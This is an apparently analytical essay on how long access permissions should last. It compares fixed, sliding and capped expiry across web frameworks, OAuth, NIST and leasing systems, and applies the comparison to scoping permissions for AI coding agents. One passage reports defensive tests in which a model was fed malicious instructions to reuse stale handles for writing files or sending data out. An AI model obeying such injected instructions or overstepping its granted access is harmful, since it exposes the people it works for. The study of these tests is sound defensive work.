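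To test the effect of ending permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never ended them. Both completed all ten runs and stayed within scope. When the agent then tried to reread a file whose subtask had ended, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. In six more cases, a live model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old handle to write files, alter version-control data or send data over the network. PORTICO stopped all six attempts and the other version stopped none.

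These scores are nearly inevitable, since one version cancels handles and the other does not. Santos-Grueiro presents the live cases as targeted checks, not as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. The paper gives little reason to worry that agents often misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work. On fourteen tasks in real Python projects, the agent touched nothing forbidden under any of the six arrangements, including one with full access.

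Ending permissions early also left some tasks unfinished. In a supplementary set of 42 runs, PORTICO completed 31, while a version that never ended permissions completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed a permission too soon or offered no trusted way to reopen it, and to agents that did not ask for permission again.

Rashidi describes PORTICO's tokens as time-limited, but the closing conditions in Santos-Grueiro's example are all events: the tests pass, the subgoal is complete, or the phase ends. If the tests keep failing, or the program that should report completion crashes, the permission stays open. Revocation has the same weakness. A time limit covers that case, so the sensible design ends the permission when the task ends or at a fixed time, whichever comes first.

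Under this rule, the permission for the checkout deployment would end when the deployment succeeds at 14:12, cutting eighteen minutes of exposure. If the deployment hung, the permission would still end at 14:30. But the agent that was deploying small corrections at 14:25 would have lost its permission thirteen minutes earlier. That is a fault only if the developer meant to approve half an hour of work on checkout rather than one deployment, so someone has to decide before the task starts what counts as its end.

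### When the task's needs are unknown

The usual objection to narrow permissions is that nobody knows in advance what access a task will need. For example, an agent fixing a checkout bug may learn only by investigating that the bug comes from a shared library.

Santos-Grueiro's results show that the objection is correct about narrow permissions that stay fixed. The study used 37 coding tasks that often required something beyond the obvious files, and ran each five times. An agent with a narrow, fixed scope succeeded in 21% of runs, compared with 97% for one with a broader fixed list of permissions. An agent that started narrow and could ask for more recovered most of the lost work, succeeding in 87% of runs, and never went out of scope.

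Noyan tried to predict which permissions a task needs from its text. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, on 500 of the 600 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The baselines were TF-IDF, a simple statistical method that weighs words and pairs of words, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that received the list of permissions and six examples. Each classifier gave a confidence score for each of the fifteen permissions. RoBERTa-large and Haiku had higher thresholds for granting risky permissions than harmless ones, while TF-IDF had the same threshold for all fifteen. The table gives the results at these thresholds. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the fifteen permissions.

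| Classifier | Tasks denied something they needed | Tasks given something they did not need | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 43% | 33% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% | 0.897 |

RoBERTa-large granted too little access more often than Haiku, which more often granted too much. Granting too little is usually safer, because a thief can't use a permission the agent never received.

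Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use that required a setting to deny fewer than 10% of tasks something they needed and to have a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest RoBERTa setting had a precision of 0.941 but denied 27% of tasks something they needed. The most permissive Haiku setting reduced that share to 10%, with a precision of 0.697.

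Noyan blames the permissions more than the classifiers. A single permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the excess risk, because it covers both harmless and sensitive tables and a classifier can only grant or deny all of it. Splitting that permission would help. Replacing the classifier with a fixed list of permitted cases for sending external email also helped, cutting denials from 21% to 18%. But the remaining denials were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no similar fix would remove many of them.

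The experiment has other limits. With 100 test tasks, a measured 21% is consistent with a true rate from about 14% to 30%. A language model wrote the tasks, and the training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually gets. All the tasks were legitimate. An attacker who could alter the task description could probably cause the classifier to grant more, and Noyan lists this as future work.

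A classifier could choose the first set of permissions, and the agent could ask for whatever is missing. At RoBERTa's rate, an agent that does fifty tasks a day would need to ask for more permissions on ten or eleven of them. Neither study tried this combination. Noyan's study had no working agent, and PORTICO's starting permissions came from its contracts.

Those contracts are the weak point in PORTICO's answer to the objection. The agent could request only files that the contract already listed as possible, so someone still had to foresee the need, though less exactly. If whoever wrote the contract had not thought of the shared library, PORTICO would refuse the request and the bug would stay unfixed until a person stepped in. Santos-Grueiro also used the same contract to score whether the agent had stayed within bounds, so a mistake in the contract would not have shown up as a violation.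 He did not measure how long contracts take to write, or how often two people would write the same one.

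## Fixed, sliding and capped time limits

The issuer of a permission also has to choose what its time limit counts from. If the coding agent's thirty minutes count from the last time it used the permission, the deployment at 14:25 moves the expiry from 14:30 to 14:55, and another at 14:50 would move it to 15:20.

### Three rules for the end time

Let t₀ be the time of issue and u the time of the latest use the verifier accepted. Before the first accepted use, u equals t₀. The issuer chooses the lengths T, I and M.

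| Rule | End time | Shortest life | Longest life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | t₀ + T | T | T |
| Sliding window | u + I | I | Unlimited |
| Capped sliding window | The earlier of u + I and t₀ + M | I | M |

The table assumes that I is shorter than M, because otherwise the cap always comes first and the capped window is a fixed one. Only accepted uses move the end time. If refused requests moved it too, a holder could revive an expired permission by trying to use it. In many standards, a limit that counts from issue is called an "absolute" or "overall timeout", and one that counts from the latest use is called an "idle" or "inactivity timeout". Rate limiters use "fixed window" and "sliding window" differently, for the period over which they count requests.

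A permission with a sliding time limit has no maximum lifetime, because it expires only if it goes unused for longer than the limit. With an idle limit I of thirty minutes, a holder can keep a permission for a year by sending one request every half hour. That is 17,520 requests, which is very little work for a program.

Sliding windows also need more record-keeping, because the system has to track the latest use. The server either updates a record at every request or sends the holder a replacement credential with a later end time. If several servers accept the same credential, they have to share the record. Otherwise, a server that the holder has not contacted for half an hour would refuse a permission in constant use elsewhere.

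### A stolen permission and an abandoned one

Suppose a program receives a permission at 09:00 and uses it to poll a server for new data every five minutes. T is 60 minutes, I is 30 and M is 120. At 09:50 a thief copies the credential. For each time listed, the table shows when the permission is due to end if the polling continues.

| Time now | Fixed | Sliding | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, issue | 10:00 | 09:30 | 09:30 |
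| 09:50, theft | 10:00 | 10:20 | 10:20 |
| 10:30 | Ended at 10:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| 10:45 | Ended at 10:00 | 11:15 | 11:00 |
| 11:05 | Ended at 10:00 | 11:35 | Ended at 11:00 |

The thief can use the permission for 10 minutes under the fixed rule, without limit under the sliding rule, and for 70 minutes under the capped rule. One request every half hour is enough to keep the sliding permission alive. If the server keeps a single record for the permission, the victim's own polling keeps it alive for both of them, so the thief doesn't need to send those requests.

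The difference between 10 minutes and 70 is due only to the lengths chosen for the example. If M were 60 minutes instead of 120, the capped permission would also end at 10:00. When M equals T, a capped window never ends later than the fixed window, and it ends earlier if the holder stops using it early enough.

Now suppose that instead of a theft at 09:50, the program stops permanently after its poll at 09:05. The sliding and capped permissions end at 09:35, while the fixed one stays usable until 10:00. If the permission should have ended when the program stopped, the exposure is 30 minutes under the sliding and capped rules and 55 minutes under the fixed rule. A thief who finds the leftover credential at 09:40 can use it for 20 minutes under the fixed rule but not at all under the other two.

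A thief who finds it at 09:34 is just in time to restart the idle period. The thief can then use the fixed permission for 26 minutes, the capped one for 86, and the sliding one indefinitely.

More generally, if the last use comes *a* minutes after issue, a sliding permission ends before a fixed one only when *a* + *I* < *T*. In the example, the last use has to come before 09:30. If the program stopped at 09:45, the sliding permission would last until 10:15 and the fixed one would end at 10:00. The sliding rule is therefore stricter when the holder leaves early and nobody else uses the credential, for instance when a person walks away from a shared computer.

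### Systems in which use moves the end time

ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's framework for building websites, implements a sliding window by replacing credentials. When a user logs in, the site sends the browser an encrypted cookie, which the browser returns with each request. With the sliding option on, the site issues a new cookie with a new end time whenever it handles a request that arrives more than halfway through the window, according to Microsoft's *CookieAuthenticationOptions.SlidingExpiration Property*.

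The sample code in Anderson's *Use cookie authentication without ASP.NET Core Identity* has a sliding window of twenty minutes. Suppose a user logs in at 09:00. A click at 09:09 falls in the first half of the window, so the cookie still expires at 09:20, eleven minutes after the click. A click at 09:11 brings a new cookie that lasts until 09:31, twenty minutes after the click. A twenty-minute setting therefore gives an idle limit of between ten and twenty minutes, depending on when the last click fell. To promise users fifteen idle minutes, a team has to set the window to thirty. Renewing the cookie only in the second half of the window is presumably meant to avoid sending a new one with every reply.

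Anderson warns that because the site takes the user's identity from the cookie, a user whose account has been disabled stays signed in for as long as the cookie is valid. With the sliding option on, a user who keeps using the site can keep the cookie valid indefinitely. The site can check each request against the user database, but Anderson cautions that this may slow the site down a lot. A developer can also set a fixed end time at login, which Anderson says overrides the sliding setting.

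Katana, an older Microsoft component, offered a sliding window or a fixed one but not both. *Sliding and absolute expiration with cookie authentication middleware* (Allen, 2014) presents code that adds a ten-hour cap to a one-hour sliding window. At login, the code writes the final end time into the cookie. At each request, it rejects the cookie if that time has passed. It also rejects the cookie if the end time is missing or unreadable, so a fault in the cap locks users out instead of leaving them with unlimited sessions.

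Adding an idle limit to a fixed limit can only end a session sooner, as long as the fixed end time stays the same. One of Allen's readers had asked why anyone would want both, since a fixed limit alone seemed the most secure option. Using both is less convenient, because a user who takes a long lunch has to log in again.

In Django, a Python web framework, a single setting can turn a fixed time limit into a sliding one. UT Austin's security guidance recommends setting the session cookie's age for an absolute timeout, and saving the session at every request to keep active users logged in. A developer who turns on saving at every request because users complain about logging in removes the absolute timeout, even though the configured cookie age stays the same.

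Uncapped sliding windows make more sense for managing memory. .NET Remoting, an old Microsoft system that lets a program call objects on another computer, uses leases to decide when the server may delete an object. Microsoft's *Lifetime Leases* gives the default settings. An object starts with five minutes, and a setting called RenewOnCallTime ensures that at least two minutes remain after each call. A call in the first three minutes changes nothing, while a call at minute four moves the end to minute six. Ignoring other ways to renew the lease, the end time in minutes is

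the later of t₀ + 5 and u + 2

Unlike the capped rule, which takes the earlier of two times, this rule takes the later, so the five minutes are a minimum lifetime and an object that clients keep calling can live indefinitely. When the lease runs out, the server also calls the object's sponsors, which are objects registered to extend its lease, and any of them can renew it.

This is reasonable for an object in memory, because the server should keep an object that clients are still calling. But use of a permission shows only that somebody wants the access, and that person may be a thief. A lease time of zero can also confuse anyone who knows leases from file caches. In Gray and Cheriton's protocol, a term of zero means a check at every use, but in .NET Remoting it means that the lease never ends.

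### Renewal on request

Kerberos, a login protocol common in company and university networks, issues credentials called tickets, and using a ticket does not extend it. A renewable ticket has an end time and a later renew-until time. Before the end time, the holder can present the ticket to the Kerberos server and receive a new one with a later end time, but no later than the renew-until time.

If tickets last ten hours and the renew-until time is seven days after login, a program can work for a week without its user typing a password again. It has to renew its ticket with the issuer at least every ten hours, and the issuer can refuse any renewal. The formula is the same as for the capped window, except that u is the time of the latest renewal instead of the latest use.

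HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys for other software and issues temporary credentials, lets a program renew its token repeatedly until the token reaches its maximum time to live (TTL). The program then has to log in again. Vault also offers periodic tokens, which normally have no maximum TTL and don't expire as long as the program renews them at least once in each period. They suit a service that runs for months with nobody to log it in.

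A renewal request counts as reauthorisation only if the issuer makes a fresh decision. If a program renews its periodic token on a timer and the issuer always agrees, the token lasts as long as it would under an uncapped sliding window. This still has one advantage over renewal on use, because a program that never requests renewal loses the token at the end of the period, however often it has used it.

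### Refresh tokens in OAuth

In OAuth, the relevant limit is how long an app can keep exchanging refresh tokens for new access tokens. Watson notes that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rules on whether refresh tokens expire, only a remark that they typically last a long time. Later documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, partly fill this gap.

RFC 9700, the OAuth security guidance that the IETF published in January 2025, covers apps that cannot store a secret securely, such as those that run in a user's browser. It requires the authorization server either to tie the refresh token cryptographically to one copy of the app or to replace it at every exchange, which is called rotation. With rotation, the old refresh token stops working as soon as the server issues a new one. If a thief and the real app both hold a copy, one of them will eventually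 present a token that the server has already replaced. The server cannot determine which one sent it, so it cancels the current token, and the app has to get the user's authorization again.

Rotation gives each refresh token a short life but does not by itself limit how long the chain of tokens can last. The IETF recommends that a refresh token expire after a period without use, and lets the server choose the period, but its recommendations on refresh tokens set no final end time. An app that exchanges its tokens on schedule can therefore keep its access indefinitely, and so can a thief if the real app never comes back to reveal the theft.

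The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, 2026) goes further by requiring that, if the first refresh token had a preset end time, no replacement may last beyond it. In its example, a user authorises an app, which receives an access token for 10 minutes and a refresh token for 8 hours. After 10 minutes the app exchanges the refresh token for a new access token lasting 10 minutes and a new refresh token lasting 7 hours and 50 minutes. Each later refresh token has less time left, and after 8 hours the exchange fails. The IETF sets this limit so that a thief cannot use a stolen refresh token indefinitely.

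The rule has a gap, however. The server must either give refresh tokens a maximum lifetime or make them expire when unused. If it sets only the idle limit, there is no end time fixed in advance, so the ban on outliving the first token appears not to apply. The chain of replacements is then a sliding window without a cap.

An access token can also outlast the refresh token that produced it. If the app in the example makes an exchange at 7 hours and 55 minutes, it receives an access token that works until 8 hours and 5 minutes, unless the server shortens it. Watson's draft forbids an access token from expiring later than the user's authorisation, so it would prevent this if the 8 hours are the limit of that authorisation. The July 2026 version of the draft was not yet a standard.

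The draft also describes a capped sliding window. In Watson's example, the app must exchange its refresh token at least once every 7 days, and the user's authorisation lasts 10 days.

| Day of exchange | End under the idle limit | End of the authorisation | Time left on the new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Day 7 | Day 10 | 7 days |
| 2 | Day 9 | Day 10 | 7 days |
| 7 | Day 14 | Day 10 | 3 days |

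From day 3 onwards, the cap comes before the idle limit. If the app does nothing between day 0 and day 8, its exchange on day 8 fails even though the authorisation has two days left. An app that knows both end times could ask the user to approve again before access ends.

Watson warns in the draft that checking two end times at every use is a potentially dangerous source of bugs, since a programmer may forget one of them. Allen's code for Katana has this weakness, because the idle check and the cap are separate pieces of code. Watson's solution is for the server to set the refresh token, when issuing it, to end at the earlier of the two times, so that its end time already includes the cap and it never outlasts the authorisation. Both the warning and the solution apply to any capped window.

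A server can check with the authorization server whether a refresh token is still valid. Watson also specifies that this check does not count as use and must not reset the timeout. Otherwise a monitoring program that checked the token every hour would keep it from expiring.

### What the standards require

Most official rules on timeouts concern people who log in. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requirements for logging in to government systems. Its chapter *Session Management* combines an overall timeout with an inactivity timeout, and the session ends when either runs out. Activity resets only the inactivity timeout, while reauthentication, in which the user proves their identity again, resets both.

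The cap therefore counts from the latest proof of identity, not necessarily the first login. A session can continue for months only if the user logs in again at least once in every period M. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* bases the time limits on how strong the login must be.

| Level | What the login requires | Longest overall timeout | Longest inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor, such as a password | 30 days (recommended) | None required |
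| 2 | Two factors | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | Two factors, including a key that cannot leave its device | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

NIST requires a fixed overall timeout of some definite length at all three levels, although it sets a compulsory maximum only at level 3. It allows systems at level 1 to have no inactivity timeout, so the sliding limit is an addition for stronger logins.

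At level 2, a user who has been idle for too long may return with just a password or a fingerprint if the browser still has the session secret and the overall timeout has not passed. At level 3, the user has to repeat the full login.

An earlier text of the guidelines, which appears in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required users at level 2 to log in again after 30 minutes of inactivity, and after 12 hours regardless of activity. The 2025 edition doubled both limits and made them recommendations.

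OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on web security, also recommends both limits. Its *Insufficient Session Expiration* page lists the lack of either one as a vulnerability and suggests 20 minutes of inactivity and 8 hours overall as secure defaults. The page, now in OWASP's archive, adds that most web frameworks supported idle timeouts but few supported absolute ones. A developer who wanted a cap usually had to write it, as Allen did, which probably explains why so many sites have had only the idle limit.

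Sessions should be limited because, as OWASP's *Session Management Cheat Sheet* explains, a logged-in user's session identifier is temporarily equivalent to the strongest login method the site used. A thief who copies it doesn't need the password or fingerprint. In *Limit user session time*, a request to add such limits to a software product, Mason quotes the cheat sheet's rule that every session should have an absolute timeout "regardless of session activity". Mason also quotes common idle limits of 2 to 5 minutes for high-value applications and 15 to 30 minutes for low-risk ones.

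The server has to enforce these limits itself. A cookie can have an expiry date after which the browser should delete it, but a thief's browser can keep it. NIST forbids sites to rely on that date for timeouts.

A cap is also less effective if a new session can start without a new login. Many websites let people log in through an account at another company, the identity provider. When the website's session expires, the provider's session may still be running. NIST points out that the provider may then vouch for the user again without asking the user for anything, so a new website session can start almost immediately. To prevent this, the website can check when the user last logged in to the provider, which the provider can report, and require a new login if that was too long ago. OAuth has the same problem. In the IETF's eight-hour example, the app has to start a new authorisation when the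 time is up, but the server may grant it based on an existing login session.

An inactivity timeout is meant to catch a user who has left without logging out, so only the user's own activity should reset it. But a server often cannot tell a person from a program. One of Allen's readers wanted to stop a web page's automatic polling from prolonging the login session, but found this hard in an older Microsoft system. NIST forbids a service from treating an access token alone as evidence that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after the user has left. The program that polled every five minutes from 09:00 would have passed any inactivity check with I set to thirty minutes, whether or not anybody was still at the desk.

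## What goes wrong when use renews a permission

When use renews a permission, the server answers each request and also gives the holder more time to send the next one. Nobody decides to grant that extra time. The person who approved the permission isn't involved, and often the issuer isn't either, because the verifier extends the end time by itself. This causes several different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

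### A thief can keep a stolen session alive

A thief who copies a session cookie can keep the session alive with only an occasional request, and few people would notice those requests in a busy site's logs. The US Defense Department wants web servers to close every session within eight hours, however active it is. One reason, according to STIG Viewer's *The web server must set an absolute session timeout value* (2025), is that an attacker could use a hijacked session "to slowly probe the web server".

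Keeping a session alive takes little skill. Cyber Advisors (2024), a firm that tests websites by attacking them, explains how to automate requests so that a timeout does not log the tester out partway through a job.

The thief's access can also outlast the break-in. According to WorkOS, which sells login software and so has an interest in the problem, a company can clean malware off a laptop in an afternoon, but the cookies and refresh tokens that the malware copied keep working until something explicitly ends them. WorkOS estimates that they usually last about a week after the cleanup. Under a sliding window, the thief can keep extending that access until somebody notices. A copied session with a fixed eight-hour limit stops working within eight hours, even if nobody discovers the theft.

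### Requests do not prove that anyone wants the access

A sliding window treats activity as a sign that somebody still needs the permission, but definitions of activity differ. An earlier edition of NIST's guidelines counts idle time from the user's last interaction with the session, so typing in another browser window doesn't reset the clock. OWASP's *Testing Session Timeout* (2022) counts from the last request the web application received for the session. A server can easily apply OWASP's measure, but NIST's better indicates whether somebody still needs the permission.

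When software sends requests by itself, those requests don't reliably show that anyone still needs the permission. This can happen through polling or a network fault. A program that never receives replies may keep resending the same request, and the server postpones the expiry each time it accepts one.

Some developers produce this traffic on purpose. Coding Horror's *Your Session Has Timed Out*, a post on a programming blog, recommends a background script on the page that sends regular heartbeats to the server to keep users' sessions alive. The post also warns that a cookie with no expiry gives a thief unlimited time to exploit it, and recommends short-lived cookies that the site regenerates. With the heartbeat running, though, the site keeps replacing the cookie for as long as the page stays open, so the idle limit measures only whether someone has left a browser tab open.

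A program may run with no user present. Suppose a manager sets up a script that reads the sales database every hour and writes a summary. The manager leaves the company, and nobody reads the summaries any more. If the script's permission has a two-hour sliding window, each hourly run renews it, so it never expires. NIST's warning against taking a token as evidence of the user's presence applies here too, since the token shows only that the script is running.

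### The issuer never looks again

A permission depends on facts that can change. The holder may move to another department or leave the company, or the user who agreed to share a calendar may change her mind. Under a fixed window of length T, no verifier acts on a decision older than T. A sliding window has no such limit because each use renews the permission, so a verifier may still be acting on a decision from two years ago.

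A flaw in Coder, a product that gives programmers remote workspaces, shows how use can keep a permission from expiring. Coder's customers can have their staff log in through an identity provider, whose token expires after a time. After login, Coder gives the browser a separate 24-hour key. By default, each successful use can extend the key to 24 hours from that moment, so a key used at least once a day never expires.

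If the provider had issued a refresh token, Coder tried to refresh the provider's expired token at the next request, according to OSV's *GHSA-3rw9-wmc8-8948* (2025). If the provider refused, Coder refused the request too, and the user had to log in again. If there was no refresh token, Coder ignored the expiry and relied on its own key.

Suppose a contractor's job ends on Friday at 17:00, an administrator disables the contractor's account, and the provider's last token expires at 18:00. If Coder has a refresh token, the contractor's next request after 18:00 makes it ask the provider for a new token, and the provider should refuse. Without a refresh token, the contractor can keep the key alive by making one request a day. GCVE, a database of software vulnerabilities, describes users keeping access this way indefinitely after losing their authorisation. The flaw has a low severity score, 2.3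 out of 10, and only someone who has already logged in can exploit it. Coder fixed it in version 2.23.0.

The contractor used Coder just as much in both cases, but he lost access only in the one where his use made Coder send a request to someone who could refuse it.

### The busiest program keeps access longest

Suppose two programs receive the same permission at 09:00, with a sliding window of thirty minutes. One copies a sales report, finishes at 09:02 and loses its permission at 09:32. The other has a bug that makes it start copying again every time it finishes. Its permission never expires, even though it is the program that most needs stopping. Runaway processes like this are the Defense Department's other reason for an absolute limit.

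Under a sliding window, a program that loops all night keeps renewing its permission, so the permission never expires while the program runs. A short burst of activity does no lasting harm. In .NET Remoting, the Microsoft system in which calls can extend an object's lease, a thousand calls in a minute leave the same end time as a single call at the end of that minute. Lowy explains in *Managing the Lifetime of Remote .NET Objects with Leasing and Sponsorship* that a busy object's lease does not grow with its traffic and still expires after some quiet time.

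The underlying question is who should choose the end date. Lowy argues that only the client knows when it no longer needs an object, and for memory on a server he is probably right, since a mistake there just wastes some memory. Jini, a Java technology for connecting services on a network, also uses leases, but Apache River's *Jini Lease Utilities Specification* recommends that a program normally let the grantor choose the length of each renewal. The grantor is usually better placed to weigh the overhead of frequent renewals against the risk of holding something too long. The specification makes exceptions for a holder that knows more about the resource's value or needs a firm upper limit.

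The client holding a permission may well know best whether it still needs the access, but that doesn't settle whether it should still have it. A thief or a program stuck in a loop will never give up the access on its own.

### Helpers that always agree to renew

Even if a system requires an explicit request for each extension, programmers soon automate the request. In .NET Remoting, the server's lease manager checks for expired leases every ten seconds by default. When it finds one, it calls the first sponsor on the lease's list, an object that can extend the lease. The sponsor returns the new lease time, or zero to decline the extension. If a sponsor doesn't respond within two minutes, the lease manager removes it and tries the next.

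A sponsor can decide not to renew a lease. In an example from Microsoft's *Renewing Leases*, a client gives several remote objects a problem to solve. When one of them returns a solution, the sponsor lets the leases on the others expire.

Most programmers presumably want something simpler, and Lowy supplies a ready-made sponsor called SponsorshipManager. Its renewal method checks that the lease is active, then returns the object's initial lease time, which is five minutes by default. It doesn't check whether the client has used the object or is likely to. When the client program closes, the sponsor removes itself from every lease. But if someone leaves the program open from 17:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday, the sponsor will renew the lease roughly 750 times for an object that nobody is using. Microsoft provides a similar helper that extends the lease by two minutes by default, according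 to Microsoft's *ClientSponsor Constructors*.

Jini's design has the same tension. Its leasing model requires "renewed proof of interest" from anyone who wants to keep a resource, but Jini also includes a LeaseRenewalManager, a helper inside the client program that supplies this proof automatically. The client may set the desired end date to "forever". According to GigaSpaces' *Class LeaseRenewalManager*, clients "simply give their leases to the manager".

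A program that shuts down can't run a helper, so Jini also has a renewal service that runs elsewhere on the network. *Lease renewal service* (Waldo, 2001), a US patent, describes the idea. The renewal service would help a mobile phone, which would drain its battery if it had to stay connected to renew dozens of leases. It would also help a service that sleeps to save resources, which might otherwise lose its entry in the network's directory, so that no new client could find it and wake it up.

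The client hands its leases to the lease renewal service and states how long it wants each one to last. According to Apache River's *Jini Lease Renewal Service Specification*, the client sets this period on its own, whereas it has to negotiate the length of an ordinary lease. In the specification's example, the service asks for 360,000 milliseconds (six minutes) at each renewal. If the client wants twenty minutes in total, the service renews at about minutes 6, 12 and 18, and asks for only the remaining two minutes the last time.

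Jini's designers saw that if its lease renewal service kept renewing leases forever for clients that no longer existed, anyone could use it to "subvert the leasing model". Clients therefore hold only a lease on the renewal service itself. When that lease ends, the service stops renewing the client's other leases, and they soon run out. The service can warn a sleeping client shortly before its lease on the service ends, so that the client can wake up and renew it without needing a second renewal service.

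This limits how long the renewal service can act for a client, but the limit is longer than the original lease. Suppose a phone holds a six-minute lease and passes it to a renewal service that has granted the phone 24 hours. If the phone then falls into a river, the resource may stay reserved for up to 24 hours and six minutes. Without the service, it would have been free within six minutes. As long as the phone keeps renewing its lease on the service, the arrangement has no fixed end.

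### Nobody can say when access will end

An absolute limit gives an auditor something definite to check. In the Defense Department's test, the auditor looks at the web server's configuration and records a finding if the server doesn't close sessions after eight hours or less. NIST likewise requires US government agencies to write down both the overall and the inactivity limits in a security plan.

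An auditor can check a sliding window's setting as easily as a fixed limit's, but can't tell from it when a given permission will end, which is usually what matters. Suppose a company discovers at noon that a bug has been letting people log in without a second factor, and fixes it immediately. With an eight-hour fixed limit, every session from before the fix will have ended by 20:00. With a thirty-minute sliding window and no cap, the sessions most likely to survive the day are those in steady use, and an intruder could easily hold one of them. The company has to find and cancel those sessions, or cancel everyone's.

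Security records have not always distinguished inactivity limits from absolute ones. In the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, the entry "Insufficient Session Expiration" covered the lack of either limit. People also used it for sites that failed to end a session at logout. MITRE's *CWE-613* (2026) withdraws the entry as not clear enough and suggests two replacements, one for timeout values and one for sessions that a site fails to invalidate. An older report that cites the entry may therefore not show which fault the site had.

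### Do short sessions stop real attackers?

Langkemper, who writes about web security, thinks short time limits do little good. In *Short session expiration does not help security*, he goes through the ways an attacker might take over a session and considers whether a 15-minute idle limit would have prevented each one.

If an attacker steals a session cookie through a flaw in the website, the session is already live. The attacker can learn the site's timeouts in advance and write a program that makes him an administrator or empties an account before the session expires. An idle limit doesn't help, because the attacker's own requests keep renewing the session. An absolute limit reduces the time he has, but Langkemper doubts this would hinder any attacker.

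He also discounts the danger of shared computers. He doubts that many people still log in to important accounts at a library, and a timeout can't protect those who do if the computer has saved their passwords or already has malware on it. If a colleague sits down at someone's unlocked computer during lunch, the session may have expired, but the colleague can start a new one using the victim's email or perhaps their password manager. A second factor would prevent this if the victim took it to lunch, though the colleague could still install a browser extension that captures the next login.

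Langkemper argues that frequent logins also cause harm. People who have to log in every 15 minutes will make it as easy as possible, by leaving the password manager open, choosing a simpler password or keeping the password on the clipboard. He says that Facebook, Google, Amazon and GitHub let sessions last forever, and he agrees with that choice. *Perpetual cookies*, a post by another engineer, similarly argues that short sessions protected people when shared computers were common, but that most people now use their own machines, with encrypted disks and automatic screen locks. NIST also worries that people will find workarounds, and gives this as a reason for having sessions instead of asking for credentials at every step.

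Langkemper is right that short expiry times do not help if the thief uses a stolen token immediately, and GCVE's *CWE-613*, which reproduces an earlier text of MITRE's entry, says the same. It adds that they do protect against "ongoing replaying" of the token, which some attacks need. For example, an intruder may want to read a company's plans as they develop over six months. If sessions expire after eight hours and cannot be renewed, he has to steal a new one for each day's reading, and each theft is another chance for someone to catch him.

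An end time gives little protection if a stolen session lets its holder create a new administrator account. The thief can do that in the first minute and then no longer needs the session. Langkemper expects thieves to do this. An end time therefore protects a narrow permission much better than a broad one.

Old tokens are a second exception, which Langkemper accepts. If a thief finds a session token in a log file or on a stolen hard drive, it has probably expired. He regards this as an argument for some time limit, though not a short one, and would rather secure the logs and encrypt the drive. But it also matters whether the limit is fixed or sliding. If a monitoring program has held the same token for three months under a sliding window, the token will be in three months of logs, and every copy will still work because the program is still using it. A fixed limit of one day would have made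 all but the latest copies useless.

Langkemper lists only human attackers as threats, which leaves out runaway programs. His argument about bad habits also doesn't transfer well to software, which doesn't tire of logging in and choose a weaker password, although people who have to approve its requests may tire of them. Even for people, the argument is mainly about the length of the time limit. Over an eight-hour day, a fixed 15-minute limit requires 32 logins, while a fixed eight-hour limit requires one.

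Langkemper calls the attacks that short timeouts prevent "really rare" but gives no figures, and the Defense Department's rule gives none for slow probing or runaway processes. His argument against short timeouts is fairly convincing for a person at a private, encrypted computer, where a session of days or weeks may add little risk. It is much weaker for programs, which can stay active forever and easily request new credentials.

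### Why standards keep the idle limit

A sliding window still works better for sessions that people abandon. NIST's earlier edition explains that idle sessions need shorter limits because someone is more likely to take over a computer when its user isn't active, for example during lunch.

A fixed limit could protect unattended sessions as well as an idle limit only if it were about as short, and then it would also interrupt people who were still working. Combining the two avoids this problem. The idle limit ends unattended sessions, so the fixed limit can be long enough for a day's work while still preventing anyone from extending a session forever through constant activity. Langkemper may be right that few attackers wait for a user to step away, but an idle limit doesn't interrupt active users.

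Combining an idle limit with a cap on total time is less valuable for programs than for people. If a program crashes after two minutes, an idle limit will end its abandoned permission early. But a program can often release its permission when it finishes, and it can run under a short fixed limit without annoying anyone. The cap is the more important limit for programs, because a program can easily stay active enough to satisfy an idle limit.

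### Fixed windows that renew themselves

A team that chooses a fixed window can still end up with a sliding one if a program requests renewal on a timer and the issuer grants every request, as happens with Vault's periodic tokens. In one respect this is worse than renewal on use, because an abandoned program keeps its access for as long as its timer runs, whereas with renewal on use that access would expire.

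An app can keep renewing its access without anyone asking the user whether it should still have it, even if the login server replaces the app's refresh token at each use. Duende Software's *Security is a spectrum* (2026) discusses whether a server should replace these tokens, which is called rotation, or let the app reuse them. Duende, which makes such a server, reuses tokens by default. With rotation, if the network fails after the server issues a new token but before the app receives it, the user is locked out because the old token no longer works. However, rotation can expose a thief who uses an old copy.

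An automatic renewal can still be a real check. When Coder had a refresh token, it renewed access automatically, but the identity provider could refuse. A renewal is a fresh decision only if a change since the last one could lead to a refusal, so its value depends on what the issuer checks.

| What the issuer checks at renewal | What leads to a refusal | Who can still renew wrongly |
|---|---|---|
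| The old credential is still valid | A late request | Anyone who holds a copy and asks in time |
| The user's account is still active | The user leaves or an administrator disables the account | A thief with a current employee's credential, or a runaway program |
| The task is still open | The task finishes or somebody cancels it | A thief or a runaway program while the task lasts |
| A person still approves | The person says no | Anyone whose request looks normal to that person |

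Suppose the company in the checkout example gives its coding agent the thirty-minute lease and adds a script that requests another one at the end of each half hour. The credential service checks only that the agent is still registered, then issues the new lease. Each lease still expires after thirty minutes, but the agent receives 48 of them a day and can deploy checkout at any hour. Over a 30-day month that comes to 720 service-hours, the same as with a permanent key limited to checkout. If the credential service also checked whether the bug fix was still open, it would reject the first request after the developer closed the task.

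## Choosing how long a permission lasts, or how many actions it allows
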